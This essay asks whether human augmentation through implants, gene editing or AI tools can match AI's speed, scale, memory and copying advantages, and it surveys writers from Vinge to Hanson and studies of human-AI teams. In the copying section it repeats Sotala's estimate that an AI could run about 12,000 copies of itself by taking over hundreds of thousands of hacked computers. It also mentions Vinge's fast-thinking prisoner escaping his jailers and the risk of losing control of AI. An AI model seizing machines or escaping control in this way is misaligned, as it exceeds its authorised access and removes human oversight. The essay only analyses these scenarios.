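# Can human intelligence augmentation match the hardware advantages of AI?

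## What is the claim, and who has argued something like it?

The matching claim is that people could easily give themselves any advantage that an artificial intelligence (AI) gets from its hardware, by augmenting themselves with brain implants, drugs, genetic changes or better tools. People usually make this claim in reply to the worry that an AI that matched human abilities might soon surpass them, because computers are faster than brains, engineers can build them larger, and many copies of one program can run at once. If people can acquire the same advantages, the AI's lead might be brief, or it might never gain one.

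A hardware advantage is a gain in ability that a mind gets from the physical machinery it runs on, such as greater speed, size, memory or reliability. A software advantage comes from being a program, whatever machine runs it, because people can copy and edit programs. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed, which would give it only a hardware advantage. He asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. But he also argued that speed alone could be dangerous, since a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would find a way out.

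The matching claim concerns only hardware. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), David Pearce, a philosopher who wants people to redesign their own biology, lists several ways software differs from genes. Anyone can copy a program without limit, run it on different kinds of machine, and edit, test and debug it quickly and easily. Most of these are software advantages, so someone who fully established the matching claim would still have to address them.

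Intelligence augmentation is any means of raising what a person can do mentally. This definition includes tools, but some philosophers draw the line elsewhere. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller keep the word "enhancement" for interventions that change how a person functions. On the usual version of this view, a calculator does mathematics for its owner without making them better at it. Erler and Müller use "intellectual augmentation" for the wider category that includes such aids. The claim that augmentation can match AI's hardware advantages is most likely to hold under this wider category. But if every tool counts, a person who owns an AI system has all of its abilities by definition, and the claim is trivially true. It is only worth arguing about if the person has some part in the result.

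Restoration returns a lost ability to a patient, while enhancement takes a healthy person above their normal level. Axios' *The tricky business of improving human brains* has examples of both: brain-connected devices that have helped paralysed people begin to speak, and implants that let rats see infrared light, which they normally cannot. Some cases combine the two. A paralysed person who operates a computer by thought regains an ordinary ability through a capacity that healthy people do not have, and Erler and Müller call cases like this "therapeutic enhancements". Whether a device supports the matching claim depends on the level of ability it produces. A device that brings a patient halfway back to normal speech may be very valuable medically, but it is very little evidence that a healthy person would gain anything from it.

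### How much the claim covers

The claim is that for every hardware advantage AI has, there is at least one augmentation that people can easily get and that gives them the same ability. A single counterexample is enough to refute it. If implants gave people perfect recall and drugs abolished fatigue, but nothing could make a person think a thousand times faster, the claim would be false even though augmentation had achieved a great deal.

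An augmentation can match a hardware advantage without working the same way. Neurons don't need to be faster if the person can reach the answer as soon by some other means. But one person has to be able to have all the augmentations together, and they may interfere with each other. Pearce describes how the neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but also became more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person fixing this by also editing a gene that governs pain, but admits that the factors to consider "soon snowball". Hardware also keeps improving, so "any advantage" has to include the advantages of machines not yet built.

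People who say that human intelligence augmentation can match AI's hardware advantages could mean that a match is possible in principle, that it will be available in time, or that it is cheap and easy. Different evidence bears on each of these claims.

The weakest claim is that a match is possible in principle. A physically plausible design would support it, as would one animal or person in whom an augmentation produced a large gain with no sign of a limit. A limit that no change to living tissue could remove would count against it. Signal speed may be such a limit, since Pearce puts impulses in the optic nerve at about 100 metres per second. Some firm opponents of the matching claim accept this weaker claim, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about superhuman AI. MIRI's *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* answers with a flat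 no, but on grounds of timing.

Whether the match comes in time depends on how fast augmentation and AI each advance, so a method that works biologically could still arrive too late. Gains in healthy people that compounded at roughly the pace of machine progress would strongly support the claim, as would a good reason to expect AI to stall or governments to hold it back. Slow development cycles count against it. Pearce, who favours augmentation, expects change through the human germline (the genes that parents pass to children) to take hundreds and perhaps thousands of years, and randomised trials of genetic enhancement in people to take decades.

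"Easy" could mean easy to develop or easy to use. A pill that took forty years to discover and then cost pennies would be easy to use but might arrive far too late to matter. Evidence that augmentation is easy in both senses would be a safe, inexpensive method, preferably nonsurgical, that gives healthy volunteers large gains that another laboratory can replicate. A need for brain surgery would count against the claim, and so would small or unreliable effects.

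### The nearest real arguments

No well-known author seems to defend the claim with both "any" and "easily" in it. People have defended related positions, most of them weaker and some about a different question.

Vinge comes closest on the question of which route is easier. In the same 1993 essay, he argued that intelligence amplification, his name for augmentation, is "a much easier road" to superhuman ability than AI on its own, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". Building up from a working mind should be simpler than finding out what a mind is and then constructing one. He used the term broadly, and thought that a person with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

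But augmentation could be easier than AI and still be hard. Vinge was much less hopeful about connecting brains to computers than about giving people better software and networks. A link carrying 100 bits per second seemed feasible to him and would greatly help stroke patients. Tapping the optic nerve might provide about a million bits per second, but it would require placing an enormous number of electrodes very precisely. He called adding a fast new channel to the ones the brain already has "vastly more intractable". He suggested experiments on animal embryos, so that the brain could grow around the hardware.

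Vinge's main argument has a gap here. He hoped to build on the mind without understanding it, which is possible as long as the additions work through the eyes and fingers, but implants that act directly on thought may require that understanding.

Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who directed the Allen Institute for Brain Science, proposed in the *Wall Street Journal* that people should use brain implants to keep up with AI. He thought methods such as magnetic stimulation through the skull would not be enough, arguing that boosting the brain requires listening to and controlling individual neurons, which for now means surgery. He hoped that future implants would let people acquire skills without trying, and that direct links might join two or more brains into one conscious mind. The science journalist John Horgan replied in Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?*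 that researchers had been trying neurotechnology on mental illness for over half a century with little success. He thought that joining neural tissue reliably to digital devices would require cracking the neural code, the rules by which activity in brain cells becomes perception, memory and decision. Koch had told Horgan years earlier that this code is almost certainly not as simple or universal as the genetic code.

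Horgan makes a good case that matching AI would not be easy and a fair case against optimistic timelines, but his objection does not address whether it is possible in principle. Koch can probably accept most of the objection, because he called for a "crash program" to develop safe, inexpensive and long-lasting devices, which implies that he expects the work to be difficult. He argues that people ought to try to match AI, and he can hold that view while thinking they might fail.

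Elon Musk makes a similar argument. He holds that people must supplement their brains or AI will leave them behind. Axios describes improving on healthy humans as his ultimate goal for Neuralink, his company for brain-computer interfaces (devices that link the brain to a computer by reading signals from it or sending signals into it). On Joe Rogan's podcast he said, "If you can't beat it, join it," a remark quoted in Forbes' *Human 2.0*. He is giving a reason to want people to match AI, and he concedes that unaided people will lose to it. Erler and Müller summarise the reasoning similarly and add that how people would achieve this radical augmentation is much less clear.

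Al Emondi, then a programme manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told Axios that a person could hand over to a computer the tasks that suit it, such as calculation and image recognition, and that the processing power of the AI models would directly add to the brain's own abilities. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, compares implants, lab-grown clusters of brain cells, and a combination of the two as responses to AI that might surpass people.

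In Emondi's view, a person gets the hardware advantage by being connected to the hardware. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has built a forecast on this idea. In his latest book, as quoted in Publishers Weekly's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he predicts that around 2045 engineers "aided by superhuman AI" will link brains to the cloud and add "layers of virtual neurons" to the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. According to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report, he also expects computers to reach human-level intelligence in 2029, interfaces to begin taking part in people's decisions in the 2030s, and tiny robots to enter the brain through its capillaries. He expects intelligence to have increased a millionfold by 2045, and concludes that AI will become part of people instead of replacing them.

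Kurzweil's position is the most ambitious of these, and the only one that forecasts a numerical gain as large as the machines' advantages might be. But its dates make it hard to use as an argument that augmentation will match AI in time. He expects human-level machines sixteen years before the full merger, and he expects superhuman AI to help build the interfaces. In the meantime, people would depend on the goodwill or obedience of systems that had already surpassed them. Mediafax also points out that this is only a forecast. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that Kurzweil has become an adviser to Subsense, a company developing a brain interface that uses inhaled nanoparticles and no surgery. His role there shows that he is serious, but it isn't yet evidence that the method works.

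James Hughes, a writer on technology and ethics, was executive director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies when Danaylov (2012) interviewed him in *James Hughes on Citizen Cyborg*. He put a more political argument to the economist Robin Hanson, who expects whole brain emulations, detailed computer simulations of particular human brains, to take over most work. Hughes thought it more likely that brains would extend themselves through AI and computing tools that stayed subordinate to the identity of the biological person. This was partly a guess about what people would tolerate, since he doubted that they would happily recognise the rights of virtual persons. He also did not want humans "shuffled off to the farm" while the virtual workers did everything. His argument was about who should control the hardware, and he did not estimate how much the biological brain would add.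 Hanson replied in *No Third AI Way*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that it hardly matters whether the chips sit in a skull or a data centre.

Pearce has the most developed argument that biology itself can improve fast. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020), he begins by granting that genetic and pharmacological self-improvement seems intuitively too slow next to the exponential growth of computing. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in the twentieth century, and the rise may have stopped in well-nourished Western populations.

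Pearce's answer is a feedback loop. Smarter AI gives people better tools for editing their genes and the mechanisms that switch genes on and off. People who edit themselves become smarter and design better tools, and the cycle repeats. He relies on what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also adapts an argument from MIRI. Humans and chimpanzees are relatively close genetically but differ hugely in general intelligence, so small changes to a mind can have very large effects. MIRI uses this to suggest that a few tweaks might make an AI disproportionately powerful. Pearce sees no reason why the same should not hold for people editing themselves.

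The comparison with chimpanzees does show that some small set of changes had large effects, but those changes took millions of years to evolve, and the comparison doesn't show where to find the next ones. AI can speed up the design of an edit, but the loop is still slowed by waiting for the edit to act on a living brain and finding out what it did. Pearce expects "biohackers" to experiment on themselves outside the system of trials and ethics committees, which would save time but reveal much less about which changes helped. An AI that can help people edit genes can presumably also help engineers edit AI, so a feedback loop on the human side does not settle which side improves faster.

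Pearce also has a reason unrelated to augmentation for his confidence that people will not be replaced. He denies that ordinary digital computers can ever have unified conscious minds. The brain processes colour, edges and motion in different places, yet a person experiences one object. How this happens is called the binding problem. Pearce conjectures that the brain binds these features with extremely brief quantum states that span many neurons, which a classical computer cannot use for this purpose. He admits that without experiments sensitive enough to detect such states, this is "little more than philosophical hand-waving". He also counts the mastery of conscious experience as part of full superintelligence, so in his view no conventional computer could qualify, however fast it ran.

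Readers who reject the conjecture about quantum states are left with the feedback loop, which Pearce offers as a fallback. He suggests that people with better editing tools could manage the threat from hostile AI if he is wrong about digital minds. But he accepts that software changes and runs far faster than genes do.

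## What does computer hardware give a machine that a brain lacks?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known list of hardware advantages in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage. His five categories are the speed of the computing elements, the speed of signals between them, the number of elements, storage, and a mixed group that includes reliability and lifespan. The boldest claims are about speed. MIRI's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* says the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, if not millions or billions.

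### Speed

Bostrom puts the peak firing rate of a neuron at about 200 times a second and the clock rate of a modern microprocessor at about 2 billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. The brain compensates by using billions of neurons at once, but this doesn't help when each step has to wait for the result of the one before. Bostrom estimates that anything the brain does in under a second takes at most about a hundred steps in a row, and perhaps only a few dozen.

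*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) separates serial power, which lets a mind finish each step sooner, from parallel power, which lets it do more at the same time. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) gives adding up a list of numbers as an example of a task that suits parallel power very well. A single processor adding 1,024 numbers needs 1,023 additions, one after another. With 1,024 processors, pairs of numbers can be added first, then pairs of the results, and the total is ready after ten rounds. Extra processors can't skip ahead when predicting the paths of three bodies that pull on each other by gravity, because each position depends on the previous ones. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a task that cannot be sped up limits the speed-up of the whole.

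Sotala points out that a mind with 10% more serial speed than an otherwise equal rival gains more than an extra month of thinking every year. Extra parallel power has less predictable effects and might not make a mind faster at all, but Sotala suggests that it could act like a larger working memory, letting the mind follow more trains of thought and weigh more considerations in each decision. He cites studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. According to a summary of his article published by IEET, some of the operations intelligence depends on may not run in parallel.

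The ten-million-fold ratio compares one tick of a chip with one firing of a neuron, and neither of these is a thought. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online essay about the chips that run language models, explains what happens between the ticks. Its example is the A100, an AI chip from Nvidia that ticks 1.41 billion times a second:

1. Language models work mainly by multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Even a tiny multiplication takes the A100 about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, because the chip has to fetch data and set up the work.
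2. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.
3. A typical large model has around 100 layers, and each needs at least two multiplications in sequence. That makes 200 multiplications, which take 20 milliseconds.
4. The result is one token, a chunk of text that is often only part of a word. The model needs that token before it can start on the next, so it produces about 50 tokens a second.

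The chip therefore goes through about 28 million clock cycles for each token. A neuron could fire at most four times in the same 20 milliseconds. The chip can handle many users' requests during that time, but this parallel processing does not make any single answer arrive sooner.

Leading models now run somewhat faster than the essay's estimate. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed output speeds of 79 tokens a second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 83 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, all at settings that allow long reasoning. These speeds exclude the wait before the first text arrives, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*.

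GPT-6 Astra's 79 tokens a second is about 32 words a second, at the essay's assumed rate of about 2.5 tokens per word. People speak at roughly 2.5 words a second and read at roughly 4, and a quick typist manages about 1, so Astra is about 13 times as fast as speech, 8 times as fast as reading and 32 times as fast as typing. Another common rule of thumb, three words to every four tokens, nearly doubles these figures. Across both conversions, Astra is between about 8 and 60 times as fast as a person, which is far short of ten million times.

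This comparison leaves out the time Astra spends reasoning before it answers. At the same setting, Artificial Analysis recorded a 237-second wait before the answer began and about 6 seconds for the answer itself, which at 79 tokens a second is about 500 tokens, or 200 words. A person who already knew the answer could say it in 80 seconds and finish first. But if Astra spent the whole wait writing out its reasoning at the same speed, it produced about 7,500 words, which would take a person 50 minutes to say aloud. Words per second is a rough measure of thinking, since people often reach conclusions without putting the steps into words and may need fewer steps.

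Faster models tend to be less capable. Celeris-1, the fastest on the leaderboard, produces 1,663 tokens a second, about 270 times the speed of speech, but has no intelligence score there. K2 Horizon, the second fastest, produces 681 tokens a second and scores 18 on the site's intelligence index, compared with 57 for Astra.

It is unclear how much faster a capable model could run. In a reply to the essay, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every connection in a model its own multiplying circuit. He estimated that this would run a model one to two million times faster than the brain, but that a model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100 (the A100's successor). Another participant objected that a single chip with enough circuits for a brain-sized model would cover about two square kilometres, and that the time light takes to cross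 it would limit its clock to about 300,000 ticks a second. The engineer answered that a designer would spread the circuits over thousands of smaller chips joined by optical links. He also conceded that slower, shared hardware makes more money, and that the physical world would limit research at speeds far below his estimate.

AI systems can run faster on the same chips if fewer copies run at once. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an essay forecasting rapid AI progress, projects that a company with enough chips to run a vast number of automated researchers at about 5 times human speed could instead run a million of them at about 100 times human speed.

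For now, a person would need a much smaller speed-up to match AI than the clock rates suggest. But even a tenfold speed-up would let someone do a decade of thinking each year. That person would still have to wait for experiments, deliveries and other people, as would a fast machine. Sandberg likewise points out that machinery responds slowly compared with the computers that control it.

### Signal speed and size

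Nerve fibres carry signals at up to about 120 metres per second, while light travels at about 300 million. Bostrom uses this difference to compare how large a brain and a computer can be if any two parts must be able to exchange a message and reply within 10 milliseconds.

If a message has 5 milliseconds to travel each way, at 120 metres per second it covers 0.6 metres, so the largest possible brain is a sphere 0.6 metres across, with a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres (113 litres). For a computer whose signals travel at the speed of light, the diameter is 1,500 kilometres and the volume about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres. Bostrom's figure is 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, which matches signals at 70% of the speed of light, the usual speed in optical fibre according to Sandberg. That sphere would be 1,050 kilometres across, about the size of a dwarf planet, and have more than 10¹⁸ times the volume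 of the largest possible brain.

A human brain takes up only about 1.3 litres, so on these numbers it could grow more than eightyfold before signal delays broke the 10-millisecond limit, though the skull and the body's energy supply would stop it much sooner. However, only the fastest fibres reach 120 metres per second, and the maximum volume falls with the cube of the speed. According to a reply to the essay on clock speeds, signals in the optic nerve travel at only 13 metres per second, far below Pearce's figure. If all long-distance signals in the brain travelled at that speed, the largest brain that met the limit would hold about 0.14 litres, roughly a tenth of the volume of a human brain.

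Computers also have to trade size against speed. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a machine whose parts all exchange signals every nanosecond has to be small. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* (2015) calculates the delay for a computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, about the size of the Earth. A signal takes 0.04 seconds to cross it, so the whole machine could act as a unit only 25 times a second, which is slower than a neuron can fire. Its parts could still work quickly on their own, but they would have to wait for signals from the far side.

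### Number of elements and computing power

The human brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons. It is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's brain but only a fifth the size of a sperm whale's, so size alone does not determine intelligence. Bostrom lists limits on the human brain's growth, including the skull, energy use, the need for cooling and the time it takes to develop. The owner of a computer can keep adding processors until money, electricity or space runs out.

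A language model's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, are probably closer to the brain's synapses (the junctions between neurons) than to its neurons. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, based on the figure of about a thousand per neuron used in the discussion of clock speeds. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* reports 1.6 trillion parameters for a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, of which only 49 billion are active for any one token. The brain therefore has about sixty times as many synapses as the model has parameters, though a synapse and a parameter do different jobs.

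Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously. Researchers usually state them in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Sotala collected estimates that included 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for doing what the brain does, and 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s for a detailed simulation that also copies how the brain's biology does it. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and that a need for more than 10²¹ was unlikely.

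The essay on clock speeds also uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, which is about what one H100 can do. On that estimate the chip and the brain have equal raw computing power, but the brain uses about 20 watts and the chip about 700. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would use 70 megawatts for the chips alone, while 100,000 brains would use 2. Nvidia has since released faster and more efficient chips, but the choice of chip affects the comparison far less than uncertainty about the brain does. One H100 would match ten thousand brains if a brain's work is equivalent to 10¹¹ FLOP/s, but matching a single brain would take a thousand H100s if the figure is 10¹⁸.

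The brain's greatest strength is its energy efficiency. But a person can't use this efficiency to gain more ability, because the body supplies the brain with a nearly fixed amount of energy. A company that wants more computing power can build a bigger power station.

In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom concludes that enhanced people could not keep up with machines, because the ultimate limits of information processing are far higher in machines than in any biological cortex, "however far enhanced". This is a strong objection to the idea that augmentation could match any hardware advantage, but it leaves open how soon machines will get near those limits and whether people could match the machines of the next few decades. Bostrom still thought that enhancing people first might be the most attractive path to superintelligence, because smarter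 people would build it sooner but would probably also manage the transition better.

### Memory

People can hold about four or five chunks of information in working memory, which keeps ideas available while they think about them. Bostrom warns against comparing this limit directly with a computer's memory, but he expects digital minds to have larger working memories and to grasp at once relationships that people have to work out piece by piece.

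The closest equivalent to working memory in today's language models is the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Most of the leading models on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard have windows of about a million tokens, or 400,000 words at 2.5 tokens per word, which would take a person about 28 hours to read. But a model does not necessarily keep every idea in its window active at once, just as a person with a book open is not thinking about every page. People can already store notes on paper, and this does not give them a larger working memory.

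Long-term memory might be easier to match. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, roughly a hundredth of the capacity of a cheap smartphone in 2014. But people take in information so slowly that he doubts whether they fill their storage in a lifetime. In that case, a bigger memory would help little unless a person could also take in information faster or recall it more reliably.

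### Reliability and lifespan

Neurons are noisier than transistors, so the brain uses several neurons to represent what one more reliable part could. Bostrom thinks a digital mind might gain some efficiency by avoiding this redundancy. People also tire after a few hours of work, and their brains start to decline permanently after a few decades, while microprocessors do neither. He adds that a machine can receive data from millions of sensors. He also thinks engineers might be able to rearrange its hardware for each new task, whereas much of the brain's structure is fixed from birth or changes only slowly.

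A language model can give a wrong answer on a chip that is working perfectly, so reliable hardware doesn't guarantee reliable reasoning. Hardware has a clearer advantage in endurance. Companies can run a model day and night and replace chips that fail. To match this, a person would need augmentations that removed the need for sleep and prevented ageing.

### Copying

Bostrom lists copying as a software advantage, but he writes that the copies "fill the available hardware base", so their number depends on how many machines can run them. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* likewise describes exact reproduction as easy and fast, provided the hardware is available.

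A digital mind can copy itself very quickly and needs only the hardware to run the copy. Sotala compares this with producing another human worker. A child takes nine months to gestate and usually two or three decades to become productive. Raising one in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, according to a 2010 estimate.

Sotala also estimated that an AI could run about 12,000 copies of itself on hacked computers. He assumed that each copy would need 10¹³ FLOP/s and that the AI could take over 350,000 personal computers, as many as the largest known network of hacked machines. He also assumed that these computers would be a hundred times as powerful as those in Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to science, whose 290,000 machines together provided about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If each copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s instead, the same machines can run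 only about 120, so copying is a much greater advantage for a program that needs less computing power.

Companies already run AI systems in large numbers. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, were running at once. A person has no biological way to run many copies of themselves. Training other people is slow, and trainees have their own goals and must learn everything from the start. A person could run many AI agents, but those would be copies of the AI, not of the person.

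The table sets out what a person would need to have each advantage, with copying included because it uses hardware.

| Advantage | Human brain | Machine | What a person would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of steps | Neurons fire up to about 200 times a second | Chips tick billions of times a second; leading models write 79 to 97 tokens a second | Thinking at least ten times faster, or a device that does long chains of steps and returns results the person can use |
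| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres per second | About 200 to 300 million metres per second | Faster connections between brain regions, or a link that bypasses nerve fibres |
| Number of elements | Fewer than 100 billion neurons | As many processors as the owner can buy and power | More neurons, or outside processors that take part in the person's own thinking |
| Working memory | Four or five chunks | About a million tokens of text | The ability to keep many more ideas in mind at once |
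| Long-term memory | About a billion bits, on one estimate | As much storage as the owner can buy | Reliable recall and a faster way to take in information |
| Reliability and lifespan | Tires within hours and declines over decades | Runs continuously, with replaceable parts | Freedom from fatigue, sleep and ageing |
| Copying | Two or three decades to raise and train another worker | As many copies as the hardware can run | A duplicate of their own mind, or helpers with the same knowledge and goals |

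## Can people using AI tools stay level with AI working alone?

People can use fast hardware without an implant. Cloud companies rent out AI chips by the hour, and anyone who asks a chatbot a question is already using such chips. The claim that human augmentation can match AI's hardware advantages is easiest to defend in this form, because a person with an ordinary brain can use the machine's speed and memory through a screen.

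In her 2022 AI Impacts essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace questions the standard argument that advanced AI will overpower humanity. She suggests that AI agents (systems that pursue goals themselves) may not be far superior to people using machines that are not agents. In her view, human abilities improve with new tools, so agents should be compared with people who have the latest ones. An AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who had image generators. If every new AI ability also becomes available as a tool, agents may never gain an overwhelming lead on important tasks. Grace accepts that agents might still be better than people, but thinks the gap might be small, which would give people more time to prevent a loss of control.

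Grace also lists three advantages that an agent might keep. It may be impossible to build some abilities into a tool without producing an agent. An agent can fit every step to the final goal, while a tool handling one part of the job has no information about that goal. And people use their own minds more smoothly than they use tools. She thinks this last advantage matters mostly for brief, minor tasks. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head may buy cheaper groceries, but for a large financial decision the effort of fetching a calculator is negligible.

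The calculator example works because fetching the calculator takes seconds and the decision takes days. If the machine did everything except the decision in a few minutes, the person would cause most of the delay. Since 2022, programmers have also begun handing whole tasks to agents, so the comparison is increasingly between agents with and without a person directing them.

### The cost of one slow step

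Amdahl's law shows how much delay a person causes. As Sotala states it, the formula is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

In the original version, f is the fraction of a program's work that can run in parallel and n is the number of processors. For a person working with an AI, f is the fraction of the task that the AI does, 1 − f is the fraction the person must do at human speed, and n is how many times faster the AI does its part than a person would. The speed-up is how many times faster the task gets done than if the person had done all of it.

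Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, and the person must still do one of those hours when working with an AI. Then f, the share of the work the AI can do, is 0.9. An AI that works ten times as fast as a person needs 54 minutes for its part, so the team takes 1 hour 54 minutes and is about 5.3 times faster than the person alone. If the AI works a hundred times as fast, its part takes 5.4 minutes and the team is about 9.2 times faster. However fast the AI is, the person's part still takes an hour, so the team can't be more than ten times faster than the person alone, even if the two work at the same time.

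| Person's share of the task | AI 10 times human speed | AI 100 times human speed | Infinitely fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| None (AI alone) | 10 | 100 | No limit |

Situational Awareness projected that automated researchers would work at a hundred times human speed. At that speed, an AI working alone would finish the ten-hour task in six minutes, while the team whose human member does 10% of the work would need 65 minutes. To take no more than twice as long as the AI alone, the team would have to cut the person's share to 1/(n − 1), where n is the AI's speed as a multiple of human speed. Here that is about 1%, or six minutes of the original ten hours.

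A person who keeps a substantial share of the work therefore limits the team. If that share shrinks until it no longer limits anything, the person may be adding nothing, and the success is really the machine's. But a small share of the time can still be valuable, as when a manager spends five minutes choosing between two plans and chooses better than her staff would have. So the outcome depends on whether the person's few minutes improve on what the AI would have done alone.

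Sotala also reports a reply to Amdahl by the computer scientist John Gustafson. People with more processors usually take on bigger problems, while the part that can't run in parallel stays about the same size. By the same reasoning, if a person needs one hour to explain what they want, the AI might do a thousand hours of work instead of nine. The person's share of the total time falls to about 0.1%, but they still set the direction. This doesn't hold if the person also has to check the results, because the checking grows with the amount of work. An implant could shorten the person's part by carrying information faster than eyes and fingers do, but the person would still need time to think.

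### AI also has to wait

An AI working alone can't speed up everything either. In the AI Impacts essay, Grace points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She concludes that we shouldn't expect an entity somewhat smarter than a person to do what a whole society does. In Sotala's example, even a fast mind that designs faster computers has to wait for someone to build them.

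Time spent waiting narrows the AI's relative lead over the team. Suppose the ten-hour task consists of a three-hour laboratory test, one hour of work for the person and six hours of work for the AI. An infinitely fast AI that could also do the person's work would finish in three hours, while the team would take four, or a third longer. Without the test, the AI would finish instantly and the team would take an hour. If the person can do their part while the test runs, the team would also finish in three hours.

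These delays are a good reason to expect teams using AI to stay close to AI working alone in work such as drug testing or construction. They matter much less in mathematics, programming or other work done entirely on computers. An AI might also cut the waiting by running many tests at once or choosing better ones. Delays caused by other people are less permanent than those caused by chemistry, because a company can replace the people.

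Grace gives two further reasons why AI's lead might stay small. People cannot easily verify an AI's values, so where trust matters they may prefer a slightly less capable team of people using AI tools. Some tasks also have little room for improvement. No machine can beat a good player at tic-tac-toe, and AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. In a competition, though, even a small lead can decide who wins.

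### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson thinks combining people with machines would give people no lasting protection. His post on Overcoming Bias responds to Kernel, a company whose founder wanted a brain chip to help people keep up with AI, and to Hughes's hope that people would keep AI tools under their own control. Hanson asks whether ordinary brains are more productive than artificial hardware at any important tasks. If not, the hardware wins on cost. Factories can make more of it quickly, and he expects it eventually to run much faster than brains while using much less energy. People grow slowly and are expensive to maintain.

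This is why he said that the chip's location hardly matters. If a chip can do every step of a job, its owner gains by running it without waiting for the brain, even if the chip is implanted in the owner's head. The argument therefore applies to closer connections between brains and chips as well as to today's tools, and it is an economic version of the dilemma.

Hanson's conclusion depends on artificial hardware becoming about as good as brains at the tasks that matter, and he accepted that it was still very bad at them when he wrote. The energy premise is also a forecast, since a chip with the brain's computing power uses about 35 times as much energy as the brain, on the estimate used earlier.

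He also assumes that governments do not coordinate. A strong enough global agreement could reserve certain jobs for people, however good machines became. Without such an agreement, a firm or country that let machines work alone could outproduce those that didn't. National rules might work for a while in jobs that face little foreign competition. But a rule that requires a human signature protects a person's job without making them more capable, so it does little to support the claim that people can match AI.

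One reader objected that researchers are pursuing AI, brain emulation and brain chips at the same time, so Hanson should have asked how the three would interact instead of assuming that only one would survive. The objection is fair for the possibly long period in which each does some things best, but it doesn't address Hanson's point about what happens once hardware does everything at least as well.

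### Experiments with human-AI teams

A team can beat a person working alone and still lose to the machine. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, writes P(H) for the person's performance, P(A) for the AI's and P(H+A) for the team's. It then defines two quantities:

- augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)
- synergy = P(H+A) − the larger of P(H) and P(A)

To stay level with the AI, a team must score at least as high as the AI does alone. If the AI is the stronger partner, this means synergy must be zero or more.

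*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, teams beat people working alone by 0.64 in Hedges' g, which measures a gap in units of the typical spread between scores. That is a medium to large gain, but the teams did worse, by 0.23, than whichever partner was better alone.

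The results varied according to which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. One study in the analysis found both patterns using the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the team 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the team 90%.

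Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person received the AI's suggestion and made the final decision. People who knew less than the AI sometimes overruled it when it was right. Explaining the AI's answers or stating its confidence made no significant difference.

In these experiments, teams did best on tasks where people still outperformed the AI, and the AI alone did best on the rest. The results are dated, since the AI systems predate the middle of 2023, and as AI improves, adding people lowers the score on more tasks. But the results may also understate what teams can do. Only three experiments divided the task between the partners in advance, and those showed a small gain that could easily have been chance. Teams gained 0.19 on open-ended work such as producing text or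 images, but with only 34 results this could also have been chance. Tasks that neither partner could attempt alone also had to be left out.

### What happened to the chess teams

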